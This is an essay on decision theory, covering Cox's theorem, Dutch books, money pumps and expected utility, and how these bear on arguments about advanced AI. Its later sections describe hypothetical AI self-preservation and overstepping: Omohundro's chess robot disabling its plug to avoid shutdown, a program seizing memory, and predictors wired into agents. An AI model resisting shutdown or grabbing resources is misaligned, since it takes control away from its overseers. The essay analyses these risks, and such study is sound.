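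Elliott argues that belief's connection with preference matters more than its other connections. If a child has overwhelming evidence that there is no werewolf in the closet but still acts as if there were one, observers conclude that he believes in the werewolf, giving his behaviour more weight than his evidence. The philosopher David Christensen has objected that credences explain much besides choices, as when an athlete performs badly because she doubts that she will succeed. Elliott accepts that a full account of belief must mention such effects, but holds that only the link with preference explains why it makes sense to measure belief with numbers.

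Even if Elliott is right about all of this, it doesn't follow that an agent with probabilities maximises expected utility. His account allows a third factor alongside beliefs and desires. He gives an attitude to risk as an example, and cites Buchak's theory among others. His account also allows agents like the predictor. Observers can still find Rosa's credences from her choices if they compare tickets with the same prize. If one ticket pays a dollar if it rains and another pays a dollar if a ball drawn from an urn is red, she prefers the rain ticket exactly when she thinks rain is more probable than red, because squaring two probabilities doesn't change which is larger. If she is indifferent when 30 of the urn's 100 balls are red, her credence in rain is 0.3.

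Buchak proved a general result of this kind, drawing on work by Mark Machina and David Schmeidler. Her representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, weaker than those for expected utility, then those preferences determine a unique probability function, a unique risk function, and a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. So even someone who insists on deriving credences from preferences can derive ordinary probabilities for an agent who doesn't maximise expected utility.

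On a stricter version of the reply, only expected-utility maximisers have credences. Rosa's 0.3 would then not be a credence, whatever she reports and however well she learns from evidence. Anyone with probabilistic credences would maximise expected utility, but only by definition. Cox's theorem would add nothing, because although it might show that Rosa's plausibilities obey the rules of probability, we would have to examine her choices before calling those plausibilities credences, and doing so would already settle whether she maximises expected utility.

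Defining credence by choice also gives up the main attraction of Cox's approach, that it applies even to a reasoner with no preferences. *Rigorizing and Extending Cox–Jaynes* contrasts the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who based probability on belief and betting odds, with Cox, who based it on reasonable expectation, and Jaynes, who based it on the optimal processing of information. Velupillai (2015), in *de Finetti's theory of probability and its Jaynesian critique*, reports that Jaynes had aesthetic, strategic and pragmatic objections to de Finetti's use of coherence as a foundation, but thinks Jaynes was misguided. Someone who agrees with Velupillai can start from choices, as de Finetti did, but then has no reason to cite Cox.

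Starting from choices also requires assumptions about choice. The Dutch book argument needs a premise connecting credences with prices. The blog post *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* states the usual one, that a person should pay any price below her credence times the prize and refuse any price above it. The post assumes that she is risk-neutral and that her utility is proportional to money, and acknowledges that neither assumption is realistic. Rosa isn't risk-neutral, so the premise doesn't apply to her.

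The premise is open to dispute even without Rosa. The post describes Cináed, who is 60% confident that it will rain and 20% confident that it won't. Someone offers him £65 for a ticket on which he must pay £100 if it rains. Under the usual premise he must sell, since £65 is more than 60% of £100. But if he weights the possible outcomes by his credences, as the philosopher Brian Hedden recommends, the total for selling is 0.6 × (−35) + 0.2 × 65 = −8, so he should refuse. Cináed's credences are incoherent, and the two rules agree for anyone whose credences are probabilities. But the argument can't assume that credences are probabilities, because it is supposed to show that they must be.

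The post repairs the argument by adopting Hedden's rule. It proves that a person who chooses by expected utility always ranks an option above one that is worse in every possible situation if and only if her credences are a probability function multiplied by a positive constant no greater than 1. A further premise about bets on certainties then sets the constant to 1. This is a substantial argument for having probabilities, but it assumes expected utility, so it can't show that an agent with probabilities must maximise expected utility.

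## Do other theorems supply what Cox's theorem leaves out?

Cox's theorem falls well short of showing that ideal agents maximise expected utility, since it gives no reason to conditionalize and does not address choice. Yudkowsky never relied on it alone. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he treats it as one of a family of theorems, and his case for expected utility depends on their agreement.

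### The argument from many theorems

Yudkowsky builds up to expected utility in steps, starting with choices that involve no uncertainty. Robert, a hospital administrator, has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives by moving the money. To rule out such improvements, he must act as if a life had a fixed price, accepting options that cost less than that per life saved and refusing those that cost more. Options too big for the rest of his budget are an exception. He doesn't need to have a price in mind or care about money.

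The next step adds a second good. Alice has eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and an orange, three apples fewer than she started with. No single exchange rate fits all three trades, because an orange would have to be worth at least four apples to her in the first and at most two in the second. Yudkowsky argues that an agent who avoids such losses must value everything it trades at consistent rates, which can then be expressed in a single unit, utility.

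Yudkowsky addresses uncertainty last. Without assuming that the agent has probabilities, he wants to show that anyone who avoids dominated strategies must multiply utilities by some set of weights, and then that the weights must behave like probabilities, for example by summing to 1.

Yudkowsky admits that some steps look weak on their own. A Dutch book requires a bettor who buys and sells at the same price, and for whom losing a dollar is exactly as bad as gaining one is good. He expects newcomers to find these assumptions "rather questionable". He answers that nobody should judge the Dutch book argument alone, because other theorems give separate reasons for weighing events by numbers. He adds that no comparable collection of theorems supports the rivals of expected utility.

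It is reasonable to cite several theorems for the same conclusion, because unrelated arguments can together justify more confidence than any one of them. Suppose a reader is 80% confident in the premises of one argument for expected utility and 80% confident in the premises of a second, unrelated one. She should be 96% confident that at least one of the arguments is sound. But if the conclusion needs both sets of premises, she should be only 64% confident that both sets are true. So it matters which theorems reach the whole conclusion by themselves, and whether their premises really are unrelated.

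### What each theorem takes for granted

| Theorem | Takes as given | Delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Cox | One number for each proposition; fixed rules for "and" and "not"; density or a substitute | The numbers are probabilities on some scale |
| Dutch book | Credences that serve as prices for both buying and selling | Prices that break the probability axioms allow a certain loss |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Probabilities; preferences over lotteries that meet four axioms | A utility function whose expected value the preferences follow |
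| Savage | Preferences over acts with uncertain results that meet a longer list of axioms | Both probabilities and a utility function |
| Jeffrey–Bolker | Preferences over which propositions are true that meet certain axioms | Both probabilities and a utility function, fixed less tightly than Savage's |
| Complete class | A utility for each action in each possible world; the option of randomising | Undominated policies maximise expected utility for some probabilities |

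Only Savage's theorem and the Jeffrey–Bolker theorem start from preferences alone and derive both probabilities and utilities. They are therefore alternatives to Cox's theorem for someone who dislikes his premises. Cox's theorem and the Dutch book argument cover only credences, while the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes probabilities as given. Cox's theorem can supply those probabilities, but anyone who combines the two theorems needs the premises of both, as in the 64% case.

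The premises also overlap. Cox's theorem represents plausibility with single numbers, so any two propositions can be compared, and a Dutch book requires an exact price for each ticket. The other four theorems all require complete preferences, or utilities that already imply them, so none of them applies to Ivy, who doesn't rank the piano against the month in Japan. Most of the four also assume some version of the idea that each branch of a gamble contributes separately to its value, which Rosa rejects when she squares her probabilities. If rationality doesn't require complete preferences, the agreement of these four theorems adds little, because they all rely on the same premise.

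Unlike Cox's theorem, a second version of the Dutch book argument supports conditionalization. Suppose the walker's credence in rain, given a forecast of rain, is 0.6, but a bookmaker knows that her credence in rain will jump to 0.9 if she hears that forecast. Her credence that the forecaster will predict rain is 0.35. The bookmaker offers her three deals, each fair by her credences at the time she accepts it.

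- Before the forecast, she pays 7 cents for a ticket worth 20 cents if the forecaster predicts rain.
- Also before the forecast, she sells for 60 cents a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The sale is off if he predicts a dry day.
- If he predicts rain, she buys back the same kind of ticket for 90 cents.

If he predicts a dry day, she loses 7 cents. If he predicts rain, she gains 13 cents on the first deal and loses a total of 30 on the other two. The rain tickets then cancel out whether or not it rains. So she is certain to lose either 7 or 17 cents. However, the bookmaker needs to know her rule in advance.

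Philosophers also disagree about what such a loss proves. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani proposes that an agent is incoherent if she would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved, much as a contradiction is false under every interpretation. On this reading, the argument for the probability axioms succeeds, but the argument for Reflection, a principle about trusting the credences one expects to have later, fails. Mahtani leaves open whether the argument for conditionalization succeeds.

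### Four axioms about lotteries

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent who ranks lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. They showed that a utility function fits the agent's ranking if and only if the ranking meets four axioms.

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
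2. Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
3. Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers some chance of X to the same chance of Y, when both come with the same lottery Z for the remaining chance.
4. Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.

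The walker's umbrella shows how the axioms produce utilities. Her best outcome is staying dry with free hands, her worst is getting wet, and carrying the umbrella is in between. Completeness, transitivity and continuity imply that she finds carrying the umbrella for certain as good as some gamble between the best outcome and the worst. If that gamble gives a 0.5 chance of the best outcome, the umbrella's utility is 0.5. By independence, she can replace the umbrella with this gamble in any lottery without making the lottery better or worse. Every lottery then reduces to a single chance of the best outcome, and she prefers the larger chance. If her credence in rain is 0.6, leaving the umbrella at home gives her a 0.4 chance of the best outcome. Taking it is as good as a 0.5 chance, so she takes it.

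Each axiom has its doubters. Ivy's preferences violate completeness, and Rosa's violate independence. Suppose a person prefers a million dollars to nothing, and nothing to a broken arm. Continuity implies that she would accept a small enough risk of a broken arm in exchange for a chance at the million. One commenter on *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, found that harder to believe than independence.

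The theorem itself gives neither of them a reason to change. Losses and dominated strategies don't appear in it, or in Savage's theorem or the Jeffrey–Bolker theorem. All three are about what follows if someone's preferences meet certain axioms.

### The complete class theorem

The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, which may be why Yudkowsky calls it the real argument. The writer who in 2022 found the proof of Cox's theorem a "black box" explained the complete class theorem with an imaginary farm.

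A farmer cares only about apples, and each apple is worth 1 to him. His field is either normal or odd, and he can't tell which by looking. A normal field grows ten of whatever he plants. An odd field grows five carrots if he plants apples and five apples if he plants carrots.

| Policy | Utility if the field is odd | Utility if the field is normal |
|---|---|---|
| Plant apples | 0 | 10 |
| Plant carrots | 5 | 0 |
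| Plant nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin between apples and carrots | 2.5 | 5 |

Planting nothing is a dominated policy, since planting apples is never worse and may be better. Tossing a coin between apples and nothing gives 0 and 5, so tossing it between apples and carrots dominates that too. If one plots each policy as a point, with its utility in the odd field as *x* and in the normal field as *y*, the undominated policies all lie on the line

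2*x* + *y* = 10

Dividing the coefficients by 3 gives 2/3 and 1/3, which sum to 1 and so can be read as probabilities. If an odd field has probability 2/3 and a normal one 1/3, every policy on the line maximises expected utility, at 10/3 apples. With more possible worlds, the line becomes a flat surface that separates the available policies from anything better, and the direction perpendicular to it gives the probabilities. For a finite problem, the theorem is that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of nonzero probabilities to the worlds.

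The theorem assumes that the agent already maximises expected utility when the chances are known, and extends this to cases where they aren't. It assumes that the farmer has a utility for every outcome, so his preferences are complete. It also assumes that he values a coin toss at the average of its results. Rosa would value an even chance of ten apples or none at 0.5² × 10 = 2.5, so the last row of the table would be wrong for her.

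The probabilities that the complete class theorem provides also needn't be the farmer's credences. Suppose he is 99% sure that his field is normal. The expected utility of planting apples is then 9.9, and that of planting carrots is 0.05. But planting carrots is still undominated, because nothing else yields five apples in an odd field. The theorem implies only that planting carrots maximises expected utility under some set of probabilities, in this case those of someone who thinks the field is probably odd. So one can't use Cox's theorem to establish the farmer's credences and then use the complete class theorem to show that he must act on them.

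If the list of possible worlds is long enough, avoiding dominated policies becomes very easy. For example, if the list includes a world in which a hidden god gives a thousand apples to any farmer who burns his field, then burning the field is undominated. One can add a similar world for any action.

### A trade with Ivy

To apply the complete class theorem to Ivy, one would first have to show that she ought to have complete preferences. The usual argument is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with less than she started with, even though she knew the trades in advance. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested one for incomplete preferences in 1997. The fullest defence of all four axioms by this method is the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). As *There are no coherence theorems* points out, Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity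 assume completeness, so they apply to someone like Ivy only if his pump for completeness works.

Let A be the piano with $100, A− the piano alone, and B the month in Japan. Ivy prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them. She starts with A. Someone offers her B for A, and since she doesn't prefer A to B, she may accept. Then he offers her A− for B, and she may accept that too. She now has the piano without the $100, when she could have kept both.

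Ivy *may* make both trades, but her preferences don't require her to make either. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley responds with a policy of never choosing an option that you strictly disprefer to one you turned down earlier. If Ivy follows this policy after giving up A for Japan, she refuses A− because she prefers A to it, and so keeps her month in Japan. Refusing A− doesn't go against her preferences, since she doesn't prefer it to Japan.

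Thornley also argues that the policy never makes an agent act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the trades and her own responses. Suppose it did. She has turned down A and must choose between B and C. She prefers B to C, but the policy forbids B because it is worse than A. By transitivity, C is also worse than A, so she gave up A for a choice between two worse options. She would have foreseen this and avoided it. If she couldn't foresee the trades, her loss comes from a lack of information, not a fault in her preferences.

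One critic replied with his own money pump. Whenever an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a cycle, and he didn't expect the agent to object. Another commenter pointed out that the agent would object if she cared about not being pumped. That seems right, since an agent can lack a preference between two goods and still prefer keeping $100 to losing it.

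Some readers raised a better challenge by asking whether the policy makes Ivy's preferences complete in practice. Once she has exchanged A for Japan, she will refuse the piano alone, just as if she preferred Japan to it. Thornley agreed that this can eventually happen, but only after the agent has turned down a wide enough range of options, which may take very long or never happen. He also described how an observer could detect incomplete preferences before then. Suppose an agent chooses A over B and then accepts a free swap from A to B, so she seems to strictly prefer neither. The observer then offers her A plus a dollar in exchange for B. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would accept for the extra dollar, so if she declines, her preferences are incomplete. The test assumes that her preferences stay the same and that she acts on them.

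The remaining disagreement is about whether an agent's past should affect her choices. A defender of the pump can insist that an agent's choice should depend only on the options still ahead of her, so Ivy must treat A− and B just as she would if nobody had offered her A. Thornley thinks this is not very plausible as a prediction about advanced artificial agents. He notes that most people let past events affect their choices, and that a machine could be better than a person at remembering what it had turned down.

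### Is there such a thing as a coherence theorem?

Thornley's title annoyed several readers more than his argument did. He calls a theorem a coherence theorem only if it states that an agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. No theorem on the usual list states this.

In the comments, a critic called this "straightforwardly wrong" and gave a small theorem to show why. Suppose that for any two possible worlds, an agent has an amount of money it would pay to move from the first to the second. Suppose also that no series of moves returns the agent to its starting world with less money. Then if it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, it would not move from 3 back to 1, even for free, because the three moves together would return it to world 1 with less money.

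The critic said the theorem assumes that the agent has a definite price for every pair of worlds, which is a form of completeness, and that these prices don't change over time. Thornley accepted the theorem but denied that it establishes what the argument for expected utility requires. It shows only that an agent's preferences shouldn't be circular, and neither Ivy's nor Rosa's are.

The critic then agreed that there are no coherence theorems on Thornley's definition, but called the definition "pretty weird". He argued that short English statements of a theorem always leave out some assumptions, so it is unfair to accuse writers of an error for omitting one. He also thought earlier critics had already made the point about completeness. Another reader compared Thornley's claim to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because nobody has proved the assumptions of the best-known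 one, Kenneth Arrow's. Several readers preferred Yudkowsky's looser idea that a coherence theorem connects avoiding some kind of self-defeat with having some kind of consistency.

These readers have a fair complaint that the title alone would mislead people about a respectable body of mathematics. On the substance, Thornley has the stronger argument. He replied that however loosely one defines "coherence theorem", the argument for expected utility still needs a theorem that leads from undominated behaviour to expected utility, and the theorems on the list don't do that without further assumptions. The omitted assumption excludes ordinary agents as well as strange infinite cases, since it rules out anyone who can't rank some pairs of options, such as a piano and a holiday.

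The two eventually agreed on a narrower claim, that an agent with complete and transitive preferences either can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser or is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Even this claim depends on the complete class theorem, and therefore on valuing a coin toss at its average payoff.

### Two cents for a switch

Rosa's preferences are complete, so Thornley's policy doesn't help her. Yudkowsky uses a simpler version of the Allais gambles to construct a money pump for people who make choices like hers.

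| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million for certain | 50% chance of $1 million |
| B | 90% chance of $5 million | 45% chance of $5 million |

Many people choose A in the first case and B in the second. But the second choice is a 50% chance of facing the first. Yudkowsky shows such a person a switch, set to A, and tells her he will soon toss a coin. If it lands heads, she gets nothing. If it lands tails, she plays A or B from the first choice, depending on the switch.

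Before the toss she is in the position of the second choice, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails. Now she is in the position of the first choice, so she pays another penny to move it back to A. She has spent two cents to leave the switch where it was. (Had it landed heads, she would have wasted one.)

Rosa escapes this version because 0.45² equals 0.5² × 0.9², so she ranks A and B the same way in both choices. But she loses money in the original lottery with 100 tickets. Suppose the switch starts at 1B, which pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and $1 million on the rest. She pays a penny to move it to 1A, the certain million, which she slightly prefers. Then someone tells her whether her ticket is among the last 89. If it is, she gets the same million she would have got without paying the penny. If it isn't, 1A is still worth 1 to her, but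 1B now offers a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which she values at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. She pays a second penny to go back to 1B, so she has spent two pennies to return to where she started.

### Keeping to a plan

Rosa loses money only because she changes her mind halfway. *On The Independence Axiom* builds its case on this point, starting from a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond. Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy independence if she meets two conditions. The first is dynamic consistency, which means she carries out her plans. The second, called "consequentialism" (not the ethical theory), requires her choice at each point to depend only on what can still happen.

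The post argues that dynamic consistency is enough to stop the pump, and that an agent can have it without the second condition. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice in 1990. A resolute Rosa compares whole plans before she hears anything about her ticket, decides she wants the certain million, and pays her penny for it. When she hears that her ticket is among the first eleven, she leaves the switch at 1A. She gets the million she wanted, and no other plan would have done at least as well on every ticket. Leaving the switch at 1B, for example, would have given her nothing on ticket 1.

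Sophisticated choice is a second way to avoid changing one's mind. A sophisticated Rosa predicts that she will want to switch back, so she sees no point in paying the first penny. But Thornley noted in the comments that sophisticated agents can still pay for things they could have had for free. Suppose the switch starts at 1A. Rosa foresees that she may move it later, so she pays a dollar to have someone glue it in place. A resolute Rosa would leave the switch alone and keep the dollar. The post's author accepted the correction and added a note that sophisticated choice is exploitable in a way that resolute choice isn't.

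Thornley also cited a dilemma that Gustafsson poses for resolute choice. If Rosa still prefers 1B when she hears that eleven tickets remain, she acts against her own preferences by keeping 1A. If she no longer prefers 1B, her preferences have changed, and the defence no longer protects the ones she began with. The post's author replied that a resolute agent's preferences concern whole courses of events and never change. On this view, she appears to act against them only if one assumes that her real preferences at each point are about what lies ahead.

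This reply is consistent, but it requires Rosa to pass up a 10/11 chance of $5 million because of 89 tickets that she now knows she didn't draw. A commenter objected that she is giving up money, which was the original complaint about money pumps. But a pumped agent does worse than she could have done whatever happens, while a resolute Rosa does worse on ten tickets and better on one. Yudkowsky's test was whether an agent pursues dominated strategies, and Rosa passes it. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* therefore overlooks Rosa, and Ivy with her policy, when it concludes that anyone who can't be viewed as an expected-utility maximiser is using dominated strategies.

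Ivy is in a stronger position than Rosa. Gustafsson's dilemma doesn't apply to Ivy, because under her policy she only ever has to choose between things she doesn't rank. Rosa has to resist a clear temptation, and someone who thinks a rational agent always does what she prefers at the time will say Rosa shouldn't resist it.

The rest of the post is less convincing. It recommends ergodicity economics, a programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters, in which an agent maximises the long-run growth rate of her wealth. If a repeated bet raises her wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails, her average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as she loses, and one win and one loss leave her with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she had, so the growth-maximiser refuses to stake everything. The post presents her as sensibly violating independence, but commenters pointed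 out that someone who maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth refuses the same bet and satisfies independence.

The author answered that the two agents behave differently when gains add up instead of compounding, because only his then becomes indifferent to risk. The commenter replied that the difference almost vanishes for small bets, and that caution does more for long-run growth when a bet could cost an agent half her wealth. The commenter seems right on this point, and the case against independence is stronger without the example.

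The post also defends the usual Allais choices by comparing the shared part of a gamble to a safety net, which lets a person take more risk with the rest. A commenter pointed out that people do the opposite in the original lottery, playing safe when the other 89 tickets pay a million and taking the risk when those tickets pay nothing.

The post also quotes a more useful remark from Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on decision theory. He holds that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that once you observe something, you stop caring about the possible worlds in which you would have observed something else. Rosa's pump needs that assumption, and the pump against Ivy needs a similar one, that she should ignore what she has already turned down. Another commenter answered that an agent who keeps caring about those other worlds can still rank whole policies by expected utility,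 and so satisfy independence when choosing among policies. That is true, but such an agent can also rank policies in other ways. Rosa, for example, ranks whole policies before she sees any evidence, and does so by squaring her probabilities.

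## What does this mean for arguments about advanced AI?

Writers on AI safety have often used expected utility to connect the claim that future AI will be very capable with the claim that people will find it hard to control. A common version of this argument has three premises.

1. A sufficiently capable AI will be coherent in its choices, because it will notice dominated strategies and stop pursuing them.
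2. An agent whose choices are coherent maximises expected utility.
3. Expected-utility maximisers seek resources and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal.

If all three are true, a sufficiently capable AI will seek resources and resist shutdown. If its goals also conflict with what people want, it will be dangerous.

### The chess robot and its plug

The third premise goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. The EA Forum's entry *Basic AI drive* lists his 2007 paper *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* as the earliest work on the idea that nearly all AI systems will share certain tendencies. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he argued that self-improving systems will want to clarify their goals. A machine that can play both chess and checkers has to decide which to play next, and a utility function lets it weigh one against the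 other.

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro imagines a chess robot whose utility function rewards it for winning as many games as possible against good players. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays switched on, and thinks there is a 10% chance that its owners will unplug it before it plays any of them. Disabling the plug raises its expected number of wins from 900 to 1,000, so it will do this unless doing so would lose it more than 100 wins, even though nobody gave it a goal of survival. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and says that a system acts on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

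Omohundro began with systems that already have goals, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to predict how any sufficiently advanced agent would look from outside. Yudkowsky argued that people shouldn't expect to spot a much smarter agent using a dominated strategy, because the agent could spot the mistake too. His summary of the argument, which Richard Ngo quotes in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), refers to "coherence constraints in probability theory and decision theory".

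Cox's theorem could help the argument only where the summary mentions probability theory. For agents that meet its conditions, the theorem supports the second premise's claim that their credences are probabilities, but not the claim about goals.

The danger also depends little on whether an agent's beliefs obey the probability axioms. A robot that gave a 90% chance to staying switched on and a 20% chance to being unplugged would break those axioms, and it would still disable the plug. A robot with Rosa's attitude to risk would disable it too. Rosa squares her probabilities, so she values a 90% chance of 1,000 wins at only 810 wins. Disabling the plug is therefore worth 190 wins to her, compared with 100 for an agent that maximises expected wins. The third premise therefore applies to many agents that don't maximise expected utility, provided that they care about what happens later and understand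 what a plug does.

### Every policy maximises something

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that an agent can be coherent without being goal-directed. He relied on an intuitive sense of "goal-directed" and did not define it precisely. Roughly, a goal-directed agent consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

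An observer who knows an agent's whole policy, meaning the action it would take after every possible history of the world, can always construct a utility function that the agent perfectly maximises. Let U(*h*, *a*) be 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. The agent scores 1 at every step, and any other policy scores less. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows randomly generated instructions. Nobody can exploit these agents, because they don't want anything that could be taken from them. But they don't seem to have goals, and they have no reason to resist being switched off.

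This is consistent with the earlier claim that no utility function fits Ivy's or Rosa's preferences, because that claim concerns a different kind of outcome. No utility function over prizes fits Rosa's choices, but one over complete histories can give 1 to each choice she actually makes. The argument for danger therefore has a false premise either way. If outcomes are things like prizes, the second premise is false, because Ivy and a resolute Rosa avoid dominated strategies without maximising expected utility. If outcomes are complete histories, the second premise is true of everything, including the twitching robot, but the third premise is false.

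Shah explains why the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can't prevent this. Most of its axioms concern lotteries. If an observer knows exactly which history each action produces, the axioms require only that the agent's ranking of histories be transitive, and putting the chosen history at the top always allows such a ranking. He also separates belief from preference, as the argument about Cox's theorem does. He thinks there are many good reasons to expect a good reasoner to use probability theory, but not much reason to assume that it ranks outcomes.

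Shah argues that a twitching robot could still be intelligent, because it could contain an excellent model of the world that had no influence on the twitching. Someone could read accurate predictions off that model. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but this depends on what people choose to build and doesn't follow from any coherence theorem. He also thinks that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because the function would have to be fairly simple.

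Preferences over histories can be sensible. A LessWrong post of May 2026, *Decision theory doesn’t prove that useful strong AIs will…*, points out that an agent's utility can depend on its own actions as well as on the resulting state of the world, and argues that this makes useful safety properties possible. In its finance example, one trading agent might care only about profit, while another might care about profit but give a very low utility to any history in which it falsifies accounts. Both maximise expected utility, and the theorems allow either. Which one a company gets depends on how it trains the agent.

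Ngo broadly sided with Shah, though he thought the matter was more complicated than Shah had suggested. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but says it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders read him as claiming only that *if* an agent is goal-directed, expected utility is the right model of it. Shah's examples don't count against this narrower claim, although Rosa's argument still does. But anyone who defends only the narrower claim needs some other reason to expect agents to have goals.

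### A force towards coherence

Grace (2021) offers such a reason in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour, but thinks the useful question is which behaviour coherence makes more likely.

Her main point is that coherence concerns an agent's beliefs and preferences as well as its actions. For example, two couples might be sitting in separate parked cars. The first couple are enjoying it. In the second car, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Someone watching would see no difference, but the second couple have a reason to settle their disagreement and drive off.

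An AI system might have a similar conflict. Grace imagines an Assistant-Bot that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, and then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for evening-only access, which is worse than the original $5 membership. If the bot internally values gym access and saving money but weighs them differently at each step, it has a reason to change, although an observer could also explain its behaviour by saying that it enjoys agreeing to things. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and a rival bot without the flaw has an advantage.

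Grace then has to show that such changes lead towards goals, and she argues that a reformed agent will usually resemble the old one with less conflict. Suppose an agent treats a red ball as worth anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls, depending on the occasion. It is more likely to settle on a rate of 12 than to start wanting to ride a dolphin, or to become fond of the exact series of trades it has already made. With a fixed rate it wastes less, so it pursues balls more effectively. Reform could therefore produce twitching robots, but this is unlikely.

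Grace claims only that there is a push in this direction and that it is "at least weakly toward risk". She doesn't know how strong the push is. Humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years, though she notes that machines have sometimes quickly acquired abilities that took evolution a very long time. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly treats coherence as something that advanced AI will tend towards but doesn't logically need.

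This answers Shah's point about what to expect, but it has two limits. First, the push acts only on systems that already have something like preferences, so it gives a pure predictor no reason to acquire any, though Grace allows that makers and competitors may put similar pressure on such systems. Second, the push works by removing waste, and neither Ivy with Thornley's policy nor a resolute Rosa wastes anything. So it doesn't obviously lead agents to maximize expected utility, even if they become very good at getting what they want.

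### The case from training

A person can reject the second premise and still expect dangerous AI. Developers train AI systems by scoring the results the systems achieve. A system that pays to trade in circles scores worse, so training tends to remove both the habit and any liking for such trades. If developers keep rewarding systems for results achieved over longer and longer tasks, the systems may come to care about results, and then the reasoning about the plug applies to them directly.

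Shah's argument is compatible with this. He distinguishes the claim that intelligence by itself implies goals from the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed agents, and argues only against the first. The philosopher Adam Bales reaches a similar view in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, his analysis of the argument from expected utility. He writes that a formal model of how an AI decides sometimes matters less than "what sort of goals, if any" it is likely to develop.

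The argument from training needs evidence about how training works, and it can fail in particular cases. Chess programs have played far better than people for decades without trying to acquire computers, because their search covers only moves on the board. Unlike them, Omohundro's robot has a model of the world that includes its plug.

But even a narrow program might acquire resources by accident. Suppose a chess program learns to search very widely early in a game. This fills the computer's memory, so the operating system closes other programs to free some. The chess program then has more memory and plays better, so training strengthens the habit. In this imaginary case, selection for winning would be enough to produce the behavior, and the program would need no credences about memory and no utility for it.

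The drive to protect one's present goals, part of the third premise, is also disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require this, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. That may be right about rationality, but a robot that ranks its options today by expected chess victories will still give a low rank to losing interest in chess, whether or not rationality forbids it. The objection is therefore stronger against a claim about all rational agents than against a prediction about maximisers.

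### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, proposes building a reasoner with beliefs but no goals. This "Scientist AI" has a world model that generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference system that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts keep track of uncertainty, so the system shouldn't become confident in one theory while others fit the data just as well.

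For example, suppose the system gives equal credence to Ruth's, Colin's and Meg's theories of how somebody filled the urn with 24 balls. After ten red balls, it gives almost 99% credence to Ruth's theory, which made that result far more likely than the others did. It averages the three forecasts by these new weights and gives the next ball a 91% chance of being red, but it has no reason to prefer a red ball to a white one.

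Bengio and colleagues suggest that scientists could use such a system for research, and that it could also act as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and the agent would go ahead only if the estimate was low enough.

The design avoids the third premise if it works, but people can object to it on several grounds:

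- The answers depend on the prior over theories, which Cox's theorem doesn't supply. A guardrail also has to judge rare disasters, and approximate reasoning is least reliable for very small probabilities.
- Anyone can turn a predictor into part of an agent. An operator could list a thousand plans, ask how much profit each would make, and have a simple program carry out the best one. If a person carries out plans that she can't understand, she is little more than an extension of the machine.
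- Answering hard questions may itself require planning, such as choosing which experiments to run or which details to model. A predictor that leaves this to people may lose to rivals that do it themselves.
- Engineers would have to approximate the ideal calculation with trained neural networks, and training might produce goals that nobody intended.

The second objection is the hardest to meet by design alone, because a predictor that works exactly as intended can still give good advice to a dangerous program. Using the predictor as a guardrail helps only if developers choose to install one or governments require them to. The last objection is about particular training methods, and neither Cox's theorem nor Shah's argument helps answer it, because both show only that beliefs without goals are possible.

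### A robot that doesn't care when it stops

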